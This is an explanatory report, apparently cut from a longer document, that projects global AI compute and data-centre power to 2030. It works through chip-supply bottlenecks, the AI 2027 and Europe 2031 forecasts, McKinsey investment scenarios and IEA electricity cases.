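Every set of scenarios leaves some futures out, and readers tend to forget them. Row 1, with fast growth, fairly open exports and concentration in the United States, is the closest to the course of 2026, but it has no story here because rows 2 and 7 make a sharper contrast. Row 6 is missing because the example assumes that slow growth comes from scarce memory and packaging, which makes dispersal implausible. If slow growth came from a collapse in American investment instead, chips would be cheap, foreign governments might buy them, and dispersal would become plausible again. Publishing the rejected combinations with the reasons lets users restore such cases. Someone who expects Chinese chip production to grow much faster, for instance, could restore row 4.

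## How is the world's compute in 2030 projected from chip output?

The Overflow and Rationing scenarios differ mainly in how fast annual chip output grows, and their growth factors, 1.6 and 1.2, were only illustrations. For better-founded numbers, forecasters start from how much the factories can make. A handful of companies control the critical steps in production, and some of their expansion plans are public. New factories take years to build, so much of the output of 2028 and 2029 depends on decisions these companies have already made.

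### A chain of limits

A leading AI chip needs a processor, cut from a disc of silicon called a logic wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC supplies most of the wafers and most of the packaging, mainly using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. TSMC and the memory makers all use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so a shortage of these machines could restrict the supply of processors and memory at once.

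A chip with no memory is useless, so the scarcest input sets the output:

chips per year = the smallest of *W*/*w*, *P*/*p* and *M*/*m*

Here *W*, *P* and *M* are the yearly supplies of wafers, packaging and memory available for AI, and the lowercase letters are the amounts one chip needs. Suppose there are enough wafers for 12 million chips, packaging for 10 million and memory for 8 million. The industry makes 8 million chips, and doubling the packaging lines would not increase output. Adding 50% more memory would raise output only to 10 million, because packaging would then be the limit.

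The amount of memory per chip also changes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, against 141 for the earlier H200. Memory makers would have to double their output in gigabytes to supply as many B300s as H200s, although each B300 is also much faster.

### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, turns these limits into a growth rate. It splits compute growth into two sources, better chips and more chips.

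Dean measured chip improvement as speed per unit of chip area and assumed it would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, Epoch AI's historical trend. Nvidia's product plans are consistent with this rate. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin, the standard chip three years later, to reach 6,000 trillion. Rubin has about 2.4 times the H100's area, which accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the sixfold gain. The remaining factor of 2.5 over three years is equivalent to 1.36 a year. Dean also measured chip production by area, so including the gain from larger chips would count it twice.

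Production depends on packaging and HBM, the two inputs that Dean expected to be scarcest. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024 and planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected it to beat that plan and assumed a doubling every year. Newer chips are harder to package, however, which lowers yields and forces manufacturers to change their production lines. Dean therefore divided by 1.2:

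2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.65

Dean estimated HBM growth in the same way. Production capacity had grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix projected 1.6-fold growth in demand. Dean again assumed a doubling and divided by 1.2, this time because memory makers were moving from 8-layer stacks to 12 and 16 layers. The two results agree because Dean made the same judgement twice, so their agreement is no reason to be more confident in them.

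Multiplying the parts gives 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23, which Dean rounded to 2.25. The result is sensitive to the assumption that capacity doubles each year. It would be 1.8 if capacity grew only 1.6-fold a year, and 2.8 if capacity grew at the 2024 pace of 2.5-fold. Over three years, annual output would grow 6-fold in the slower case and 22-fold in the faster one, compared with 11-fold in Dean's.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
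|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (million H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Annual output (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Installed stock, end of year (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Total cost of ownership per H100e ($ thousand) | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Spending on AI data centres ($ billion) | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
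| Power per H100e, whole data centre (kW) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Power for all AI data centres (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The third row is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. Speed per area rises faster than the trend in 2027 because Dean expected a wave of chips specialised for inference. If it stayed on trend, at 2.2, output that year would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

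#### Why growth was expected to slow after 2027

The supply of logic wafers hardly limits AI chip production through 2027. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production families in 2023. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. Until then, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers.

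This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because AI's share of the wafers cannot exceed 100%. Once the share stops rising, AI chip production can grow only as fast as total wafer capacity, which Dean put at about 15% a year. Dean expected production growth to slow from 1.65x a year to around 1.25x after 2027, which would still let AI's share rise by about 9% a year (1.25 / 1.15 ≈ 1.09).

The forecast ends in 2027, but its assumptions can extend it to 2030. If wafer supply grew 1.25-fold a year and speed per area kept improving 1.35-fold, annual output would grow about 1.69-fold a year. It would reach 101 million H100e in 2028, 171 million in 2029 and 288 million in 2030, and the stock would be about 660 million at the end of 2030. If output instead grew 2.25-fold every year, the stock would be about 1.2 billion. The wafer assumption, which Dean covers in a single sentence, therefore lowers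 the projected 2030 stock by almost half.

### The Europe 2031 revision

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, projected a world total of 435 GW by 2030. This is hard to reconcile with Dean's expected slowdown, because 660 million H100e would need only about 410 GW even if power per H100e stayed at the 0.62 kW implied by the 2027 totals.

Europe 2031 starts from the AI Futures Project's work but projects a lower total. It projects that supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography, will slow growth from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, compared with a historical rate of 3.4-fold. On this basis, the world's AI data centres grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031.

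A slowdown in yearly growth compounds into a large difference by 2030. If the stock starts at 30 GW and grows by a factor of 2.25 every year, it multiplies by about 26 in four years and reaches 769 GW. If the yearly factors are 2.2, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4, it multiplies by about 9 and reaches 281 GW. After two years the gap is only about 20%, so a planner in 2028 could have trouble telling which path the world was on.

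One more year at 1.25 takes the slowing path close to the published total:

| Start of year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over the previous year | | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| Stock (GW, whole data centres) | 30 | 66 | 125 | 201 | 281 | 351 |
| Added during the previous year (GW) | | 36 | 59 | 75 | 80 | 70 |

These intermediate rates are a reconstruction, but they suggest that the 370 GW figure is for the start of 2031, or equivalently the end of 2030. If it is for the end of 2031 instead, the stock a year earlier would be about 300 GW.

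In the last row of the table, compute grows by a factor of only 1.25, so the world adds less capacity in 2030 than in 2029. A shortage of EUV machines could keep chip output flat, but it would not make output fall while ASML was still delivering more machines. Heavy retirement of old chips could explain the drop, since the stock would then grow by less than the factories produced. The 1.25 figure may also be too low. Dean used it for growth in chip production, before counting any improvement in the chips, whereas Europe 2031 applies it to total compute.

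It is also unclear whether Europe 2031's growth rates describe computing power or electrical power. The historical rate of 3.4 is close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the computing power of the world's AI chips, measured in H100e, had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Europe 2031's total is in gigawatts, which grow more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. In Dean's table, the average power per H100e falls by about 16% a year. If the growth rates describe H100e, the same slowdown would lead to only about 155 GW. If they describe gigawatts, the stock in H100e would grow about 30-fold instead of 12-fold. A grid operator could therefore overestimate power demand, or an AI developer underestimate compute growth, by a factor of more than two.

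### Could the EUV machines make that much?

Europe 2031 checks its compute total against the number of EUV machines. Based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, it assumes that there will be around 700 by 2031. In theory, these machines could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. Europe 2031 then assumes that half of the capacity goes to AI, which leaves 390 to 430 GW. This is more than its own total of 373 GW before rounding.

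This kind of calculation uses the number of wafers a machine can expose in a year, the number of exposures each wafer needs, the share of chips that work and the power each chip draws. Suppose the number of machines rose evenly from 300 at the start of 2026 (an illustrative figure) to 700 at the end of 2031. That gives 3,000 machine-years, so each machine would have to make enough chips each year to draw 0.26 to 0.29 GW.

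The assumption that AI gets half of the capacity matters most. Since 30 GW existed at the start, the machines have to supply another 343 GW to reach the forecast 373 GW, or all 373 GW if today's chips retire by 2030. That takes 39% to 48% of their output over the whole period. If AI's share averaged only a quarter, the ceiling would be 195 to 218 GW, far below the forecast.

AI's recent share was much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Suppose AI's share of EUV capacity was also 11% in 2025 and grew 1.35-fold a year. With the illustrative machine numbers above, AI's share would average 40% from 2026 to 2031, but only by reaching two-thirds in 2031. All other users would then have somewhat less capacity than in 2025, despite the growth in the number of machines. This calculation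 may overstate how hard it would be for AI to average half of EUV capacity, because the 11% leaves out EUV work on memory, where AI's share is larger. Still, reaching that average would require a large shift away from phones and computers.

Such a shift has begun. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) cites forecasts that memory shortages and high prices would shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

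Europe 2031 also does not specify whether the 780 to 870 GW covers only the chips or whole data centres. If it covers only the chips, the ceiling for data centres is about twice as high and the test is easy to pass.

The EUV check only weakly supports the 370 GW total, because it shows that the total is possible but doesn't test whether memory and packaging will keep up. It is more useful for ruling out fast growth. Thirty gigawatts growing 2.25-fold a year would reach about 1,730 GW in five years, twice the theoretical maximum if all EUV capacity went to AI chips. If the 2.25-fold growth is instead in H100e, and power per H100e keeps falling by 16% a year, the total would be about 720 GW. That is below the maximum but would require roughly 80% to 90% of all EUV capacity.

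### What sales show so far

By late 2026, growth in chip sales had not slowed to the rates in these forecasts. Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 came on the market and demand surged after ChatGPT's release.

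It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of further deceleration, but it is not statistically significant and may also reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 fiscal quarter, according to Epoch AI, so a jump in late 2026 or early 2027 would not be surprising.

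The annual growth factor of 2.5 is for newly installed compute, while the older 3.3 is for the total stock and includes the boom of 2023. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a time because it started from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. Over the four years to 2030, a rate of 3.3 would multiply compute by 119, compared with 39 at a rate of 2.5.

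Under Dean's split, if speed per area still improves 1.35-fold a year, the current 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power means that factories' output of chip area is growing about 1.85-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The number of chips therefore grew by a factor of 1.65, and computing power per chip by about 1.2. A single quarter can't establish a trend, but it shows that a change of product can make compute grow much faster than the number of chips.

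### Which input was scarcest in 2026?

The component that most limits chip output has changed several times. According to Epoch AI's component data, the four American chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025, so packaging was the tightest limit. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and their share fell to 80–85%. Meanwhile, they were buying more memory for chips such as the B300, and by the second half of 2025 they were using almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

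The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, and its share of component costs rose from roughly half to two-thirds. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

| Input | Evidence from 2024 and 2025 | Evidence from 2026 | Time needed to expand |
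|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | The main limit until early 2025, then easier | "Tight but easing" in May, "extremely tight" in July | At least 7–9 months for equipment |
| HBM | The main limit from 2025 | All three suppliers effectively sold out, with shortages expected through 2027 | Several years for new factories |
| Logic wafers | A softer limit, with AI taking about 11% | 3-nanometre lines full, 2-nanometre capacity booked through 2028 | Two to four years, sometimes longer |

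Logic became scarce sooner than Dean expected. TSMC's production lines for its 3-nanometre generation of chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year, according to CNAS, they were near or above 100%, partly because TSMC was postponing maintenance. AI still used a small share of all leading-edge wafers, but the newest AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7, need this generation. An average across all advanced wafers therefore doesn't show the shortage.

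Packaging also remained tight. In May, CNAS described it as "tight but easing", a description it took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. On 16 July, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that advanced wafers and packaging were all in short supply. The main constraint can also differ between companies. A shortage of CoWoS reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, even though memory was the tighter constraint for the industry as a whole.

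Of the inputs to AI chips, HBM has the strongest evidence of being the scarcest in 2026. Epoch AI estimated the share of HBM supply that chip designers used, whereas much of the evidence on wafers and packaging comes from trade reports and company executives. Suppliers have an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds what they can make. In October, Li and Bye (2026) still treated HBM as the bottleneck in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, using projected HBM shipments to calculate how many AI chips the industry could build through 2027.

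For 2030, the time it takes to expand each input matters more than the current ranking. TSMC can relieve a packaging shortage fairly quickly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the lead time for equipment at seven to nine months or more. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a translated news summary, gives a capacity of 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. If that doubling takes two years, capacity grows 1.41-fold a year. Combined with chips that improve 1.35-fold a year, that would allow compute output to grow about 1.9-fold a year, noticeably below the current 2.5-fold. This is a rough figure based on unconfirmed plans, and chip designers can also turn to other packagers, such as Intel and Amkor.

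Memory is harder to expand because its makers can switch only a limited number of lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for more than half of DRAM demand, so its share can at most double. Dean applied a ceiling on AI's share only to logic wafers, but AI is closer to that ceiling in memory.

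#### Why suppliers did not build sooner

Chip makers had reasons for caution. After the pandemic they expanded to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, because customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them. Memory makers have gone through many such cycles, and the number of significant producers has fallen from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the major memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had already started. TSMC's Wei said he was "very nervous" about demand for AI.

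Those cuts limit output now, and the later increases will take time to raise it. A logic factory that starts construction in 2026 would typically open between 2028 and 2030. SK Hynix's chief executive thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030, while Wei expects TSMC's supply to catch up with demand in 2027. If suppliers have invested heavily enough, growth could dip in 2027 and 2028 and pick up again at the end of the decade. Dean projects a single slowdown and Europe 2031 projects a steady decline, so neither includes such a rebound. Fear of another glut could also keep suppliers from building enough for growth to recover.

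### Why the unit changes the growth rate

All of these projections count operations per second or watts. Neither directly measures how much work the chips can do for users, especially when they run agents.

To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If each step requires 400 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, the system can take at most 20 steps a second, however fast it calculates. Operators produce more text per read by serving many users at once. But the chip must separately read each agent's record of its task so far, which becomes large on a long task. Big models also run across many chips, so their speed depends on the links between chips as well.

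*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduces an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication as well as calculating speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combines this index with sales data to produce the growth rates given earlier, 4.6-fold for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The first growth factor is almost 1.8 times the second. If that difference continued, H100e would understate the growth in capacity for agents by a factor of three over two years and about ten over four.

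One year of data is too little to project the gap that far, especially as it may include a one-off gain from a new generation of hardware. The direction is plausible, though, because CNAS reports that the total speed at which the world's HBM can deliver data has been growing more than fourfold a year. If memory stays scarce, designers might make chips with less HBM for each unit of calculating speed. The gap could then narrow or reverse, because capacity for agents would grow more slowly than H100e.

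Even a perfect index of inference would not settle the number of agents, because models differ so much in how much compute they need. Li and Bye calculated that the hardware that HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 make possible could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if it ran the most capable models. If it ran the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could match 8 billion. Demand is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it. Li and Bye, however, warn that the chips now on order could produce a glut of agents.

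## What do investment and electricity imply, and why do forecasts disagree?

Even if factories can make enough chips for 370 GW of AI data centres, someone has to pay for the chips, house them and power them. Most forecasts for 2030 that start from investment or electricity are much lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, expects all the world's data centres, including those that run no AI, to use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW.

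### From dollars to gigawatts

The best-known investment scenarios are in *The cost of compute* (2025), by the consulting firm McKinsey. It projects demand for 156 GW of AI data-centre capacity in 2030. Companies would spend $5.2 trillion to add 125 GW of this between 2025 and 2030, which implies that about 31 GW already existed at the start. Each added gigawatt would cost about $42 billion, with $25 billion for chips and other computing hardware, $10 billion for power supply and cooling, and $6 billion for land and construction. Data centres for other kinds of computing would cost a further $1.5 trillion.

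| Scenario | AI capacity added (GW) | AI capacity in 2030 (GW) | Cost ($ trillion) | Cost per added GW ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 | 109 | 3.7 | 47 |
| Central | 125 | 156 | 5.2 | 42 |
| Accelerated | 205 | 236 | 7.9 | 39 |

The average cost per gigawatt falls from one row to the next because part of the spending doesn't depend on how much capacity companies add. The accelerated scenario has 127 GW more than the constrained one and costs $4.2 trillion more, or $33 billion per extra gigawatt. At that rate, added capacity accounts for all but about $1.1 trillion of the spending in every scenario. McKinsey does not explain this remainder, but it could be the cost of replacing outdated chips in existing sites. For a planner estimating the effect of adding or cutting one gigawatt, $33 billion is a better figure than the average.

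Other evidence points to a similar figure. Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost about $32 billion per gigawatt of site power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes $10 billion per gigawatt for the building and, in its projection for 2030, about $22 billion for the hardware. McKinsey's average is higher partly because it includes power plants and transmission lines. McKinsey also doesn't specify whether its gigawatts cover cooling.

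McKinsey describes its scenarios in terms of demand and names two main uncertainties: whether companies can turn AI into profit, and how quickly chips and models become more efficient. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost 18 times less to train than OpenAI's GPT-4o and 36 times less to run. McKinsey expected extra experimentation and training to absorb most such savings. But it also cites supply bottlenecks and geopolitical uncertainty in explaining its constrained scenario, so either a shortage of transformers or a shortage of customers could lead to 78 GW. An investor's finished data centres would fill up at high prices if transformers were scarce, but stand partly empty if customers were.

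### What companies are spending

The capital expenditure of five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and in April 2026 the IEA expected it to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Fortune (2026) gives a similar figure for the four biggest hyperscalers, up from just over $200 billion in 2024. By July, the expected total for 2026 had reached $745 billion, according to Morales in Tom's Hardware. At McKinsey's average cost per GW, $400 billion would buy about 10 GW and $745 billion about 18 GW. The conversion is rough because some of the money goes to offices, warehouses and older kinds of computing, and companies pay for much of a data centre long before it opens.

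Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025* reports an IEA estimate of $580 billion for worldwide data centre investment in 2025, about 1.45 times the spending of the five companies. If the same ratio held in 2026, the world total would be about $1 trillion.

McKinsey's scenarios then imply different rates of growth in investment, assuming that the $1.5 trillion for other computing is the same in all three and that all the spending occurs from 2026 to 2030. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, investment would have to grow by about 2% a year in the constrained scenario, 15% in the central one and 32% in the accelerated one. The large companies' spending grew by about 75% in 2026, so even the accelerated scenario assumes a marked slowdown. However, some of that increase came from higher prices, especially for memory, and added no capacity.

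Europe 2031 projects 370 GW, which would require adding about 340 GW. At $32–42 billion per GW, this would cost $11–14 trillion, two to three times McKinsey's central figure. The largest annual addition in the earlier reconstruction of that path is 80 GW, which would cost $2.6–3.4 trillion.

### Commitments, borrowing and unbuilt projects

Companies have promised much more than they have spent. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had over $3 trillion of future commitments by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Alphabet's share exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's exceeded $800 billion.

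Dividing $3 trillion by $42 billion per GW gives 71 GW, but this is not a sound estimate of what the companies will build. About $1.3 trillion of the total is future rent. Nearly half of Meta's commitments are for data-centre leases that have not started, with payments spread over up to 30 years. If the leases ran for 20 years on average, the five companies would pay about $65 billion a year, or $260 billion in the four years to the end of 2030. Rent also covers the landlord's interest and profit. The remaining $1.9 trillion is purchase commitments, which include energy, Meta's consumer devices, and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. However, the total leaves out existing leases and debt.

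Totals from different months do not form a trend, because they cover different companies. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* appeared in July. In August, Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley had found roughly $3 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheets of seven companies, and another $770 billion of debt and leases on the balance sheets. Because the seven include Nvidia, the commitments total may count the same chips twice, once when Nvidia orders parts for them and again when a hyperscaler orders the finished product.

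#### Who pays

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. The usual measure of this ability is free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. Meta's free cash flow was 91% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, The Next Web reported. By late October, both Meta and Alphabet had negative free cash flow. Oracle's had turned negative first. Oracle expects it to be positive again by 2028 and plans to use supplier financing and customers' advance payments until then.

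In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Luria as saying that the companies were "essentially exhausting their available capital". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the situation to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when it also invested long before demand caught up. Either could be right, but how much we can infer about 2030 from a company's plan depends on how the company funds it. A company that pays from its own profits can continue when investors have doubts, while one that borrows needs lenders to agree again every year, so its plan for 2029 depends partly on interest rates and market confidence in 2028. The IEA likewise considers data-centre investment too large for company balance sheets alone and expects its pace to follow market sentiment.

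The hyperscalers also depend on the same few customers. The IEEE ComSoc blog post *Ookla* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the major cloud providers hold. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on rented compute in 2025, so it can honour contracts of this size only if its revenue or fundraising grows enormously. If either developer ran short of money, several hyperscalers would probably cut their plans at once, so their announcements are not independent evidence of demand.

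#### What the queue for power contains

Grid operators have a similar problem with connection requests. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand and 40% of what McKinsey's central scenario adds worldwide, so most of these projects are unlikely to open by 2030.

The IEA used satellites to track American plans for data centres with their own gas-fired power plants, and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. Even finished sites may use much less power than their owners requested, because operators tend to ask for a larger connection than they need at first and fill the buildings gradually. If a fifth of the 50 GW of British proposals went ahead and drew 70% of the requested power on average, they would add 7 GW of demand. This only illustrates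 how much the two adjustments matter, because the one-fifth rate comes from a different country and type of project.

### The energy agency's four cases

IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a report from April 2025, works forward from equipment. The main input to its model is the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, which reflect both demand and supply limits. Shipments determine how many servers are in use, and these in turn determine how much power the servers, storage, networking and cooling need. To get from power to annual electricity use, one also has to know how hard the equipment works:

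TWh per year = capacity in GW × average load × 8.76

The last number reflects the 8,760 hours in a year. One gigawatt at 70% load uses about 6.1 TWh.

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024. In the IEA's Base Case they use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption by accelerated servers, which contain AI chips, grows by 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional ones. Three other cases vary the assumptions, and the differences are easiest to see in 2035:

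| Case | What it assumes | TWh in 2035 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, stronger supply chains, more flexible siting and power supply | Over 1,700 | About 4.4% |
| Base | Industry projections, within expected supply limits | About 1,200 | About 3% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services as Base, met with less electricity | About 970 | 2.6% |
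| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | About 700 | Under 2% |

Like McKinsey's constrained scenario, Headwinds is ambiguous because it combines weak demand with obstructed supply. The High Efficiency Case depends on people not using more AI when it becomes cheaper to run, which is doubtful. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses such as agents and video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Despite these efficiency gains, electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

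#### The 2026 updates

In April 2026 the IEA put data-centre electricity consumption in 2025 at 485 TWh, 17% more than in 2024, and projected 950 TWh for 2030. It projected that consumption by AI-focused data centres would triple over the same five years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the 2025 report, notes that the agency significantly revised only the near-term part of its Lift-Off Case, lowering it because of physical limits on construction.

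The central figure barely moved even though investment had surged, because supply had also tightened. Orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory became scarce. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides, shows bottlenecks including transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a timeline that runs to six years. Developers can avoid the grid by generating power on site, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But they must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need to ensure reliability, and they are competing for the same scarce turbines. The IEA sees more room for a high outcome after 2030, once new factories and power lines are ready.

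There has been one later update. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported on 19 November that data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes firmly developed policies even if not yet in force. That is at most a small increase and may only be rounding. Evans (2026), in the climate publication Carbon Brief, found that the agency's main scenarios had changed little from the previous year despite the energy crisis around the Strait of Hormuz.

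### The largest single site

Some widely quoted figures for 2030 describe one data centre or one training run instead of the world total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to 57 that had ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. From 2019 to 2025, the computing power of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip growing at the same rate. Each year, power needs doubled and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold.

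The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, 300 MW of power and $7 billion of hardware. If the trends continue, the largest system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, need 9,000 MW and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for the buildings. Its computing power would equal about 20 million H100 chips, as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025.

Pilz and co-authors consider the chips and the money feasible but doubt that one site could get 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect companies to spread large training runs over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The largest run could then need more power than the largest site. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for utilities, estimated in 2025 that the largest training run in 2030 would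 need 4 to 16 GW. In Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Sevilla and colleagues had extrapolated 6 GW. They also expected chip production to grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year, which Pilz and co-authors convert into 7.4 million to 144 million chips in 2030.

None of these numbers determines the world total. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way. If a 9 GW run had the same share in 2030, the total would be 360 GW. With a 6% share, it would be 150 GW, close to McKinsey's central scenario.

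### How much AI capacity was there at the start of 2026?

Estimates of existing AI capacity range from just over 10 GW to about 30 GW, although they may all describe the same chips. At the rate for OpenAI's fleet, each H100e needs about 1.1 kW of IT power, which corresponds to roughly 0.7 kW for the chips alone and 1.4 kW for the whole data centre. The total then depends on how many of the chips sold were already running:

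| Chips counted, end of 2025 | Chips alone (GW) | All IT equipment (GW) | Whole data centres (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 million H100e sold | 14 | 22 | 29 |
| 16 million running, with a one-quarter delay | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| 12 million running, with a two-quarter delay | 9 | 13 | 17 |

The date of an estimate matters just as much. The stock measured in H100e tripled during 2025. If power per H100e fell by 16%, as in Romeo Dean's forecast, the stock in gigawatts grew about 2.5-fold. A total of 30 GW at the end of the year would then have been 12 GW at the beginning, so two analysts using the same definition could differ by more than a factor of two if one wrote in January and the other in December.

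Average power draw is lower still. In the IEA's Base Case, consumption by accelerated servers grows almost fivefold from 2024 to 2030 and accounts for almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh, so these servers must have used about 65 TWh in 2024. If their consumption grew by 30% to 50% in 2025, it would have reached 85 to 98 TWh, an average of 10 to 11 GW excluding cooling.

McKinsey's implied 31 GW is close to the 30 GW that Europe 2031 gives for the start of 2026, but the match may be a coincidence. McKinsey published its figure early in 2025, when chip sales would have supported less than half that capacity. The figure covers data centres "equipped to handle AI processing loads", which may include space and power that AI chips did not yet use.

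These figures are all out of date now. If cumulative sales are close to 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, and average power per H100e has fallen by another 16%, the chips and the buildings that house them would need about 60 GW.

### Why the totals for 2030 differ

The 370 GW figure is the most that the data centres could draw, while the IEA's 108 GW is an average over the year, so the 3.4-fold ratio between them overstates the difference in electricity use. At an average load of 70%, 370 GW of capacity would use about 2,270 TWh a year, or 2.4 times the IEA's 950 TWh.

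Some of the remaining difference comes from timing. The IEA counts electricity used over the whole of 2030, while 370 GW is the capacity at one date, probably the end of that year. Sites that open in December 2030 use almost no electricity that year. Europe 2031 may also mean the end of 2031. The table applies these corrections one after another, and then a lower load.

| Reading of the 370 GW figure | AI electricity use in 2030 (TWh) |
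|---|---|
| All of it runs throughout 2030, at 70% load | 2,270 |
| Companies reach 370 GW only at the end of 2030 | 2,040 |
| They reach it only at the end of 2031 | 1,580 |
| The same, with a load of 50% | 1,130 |

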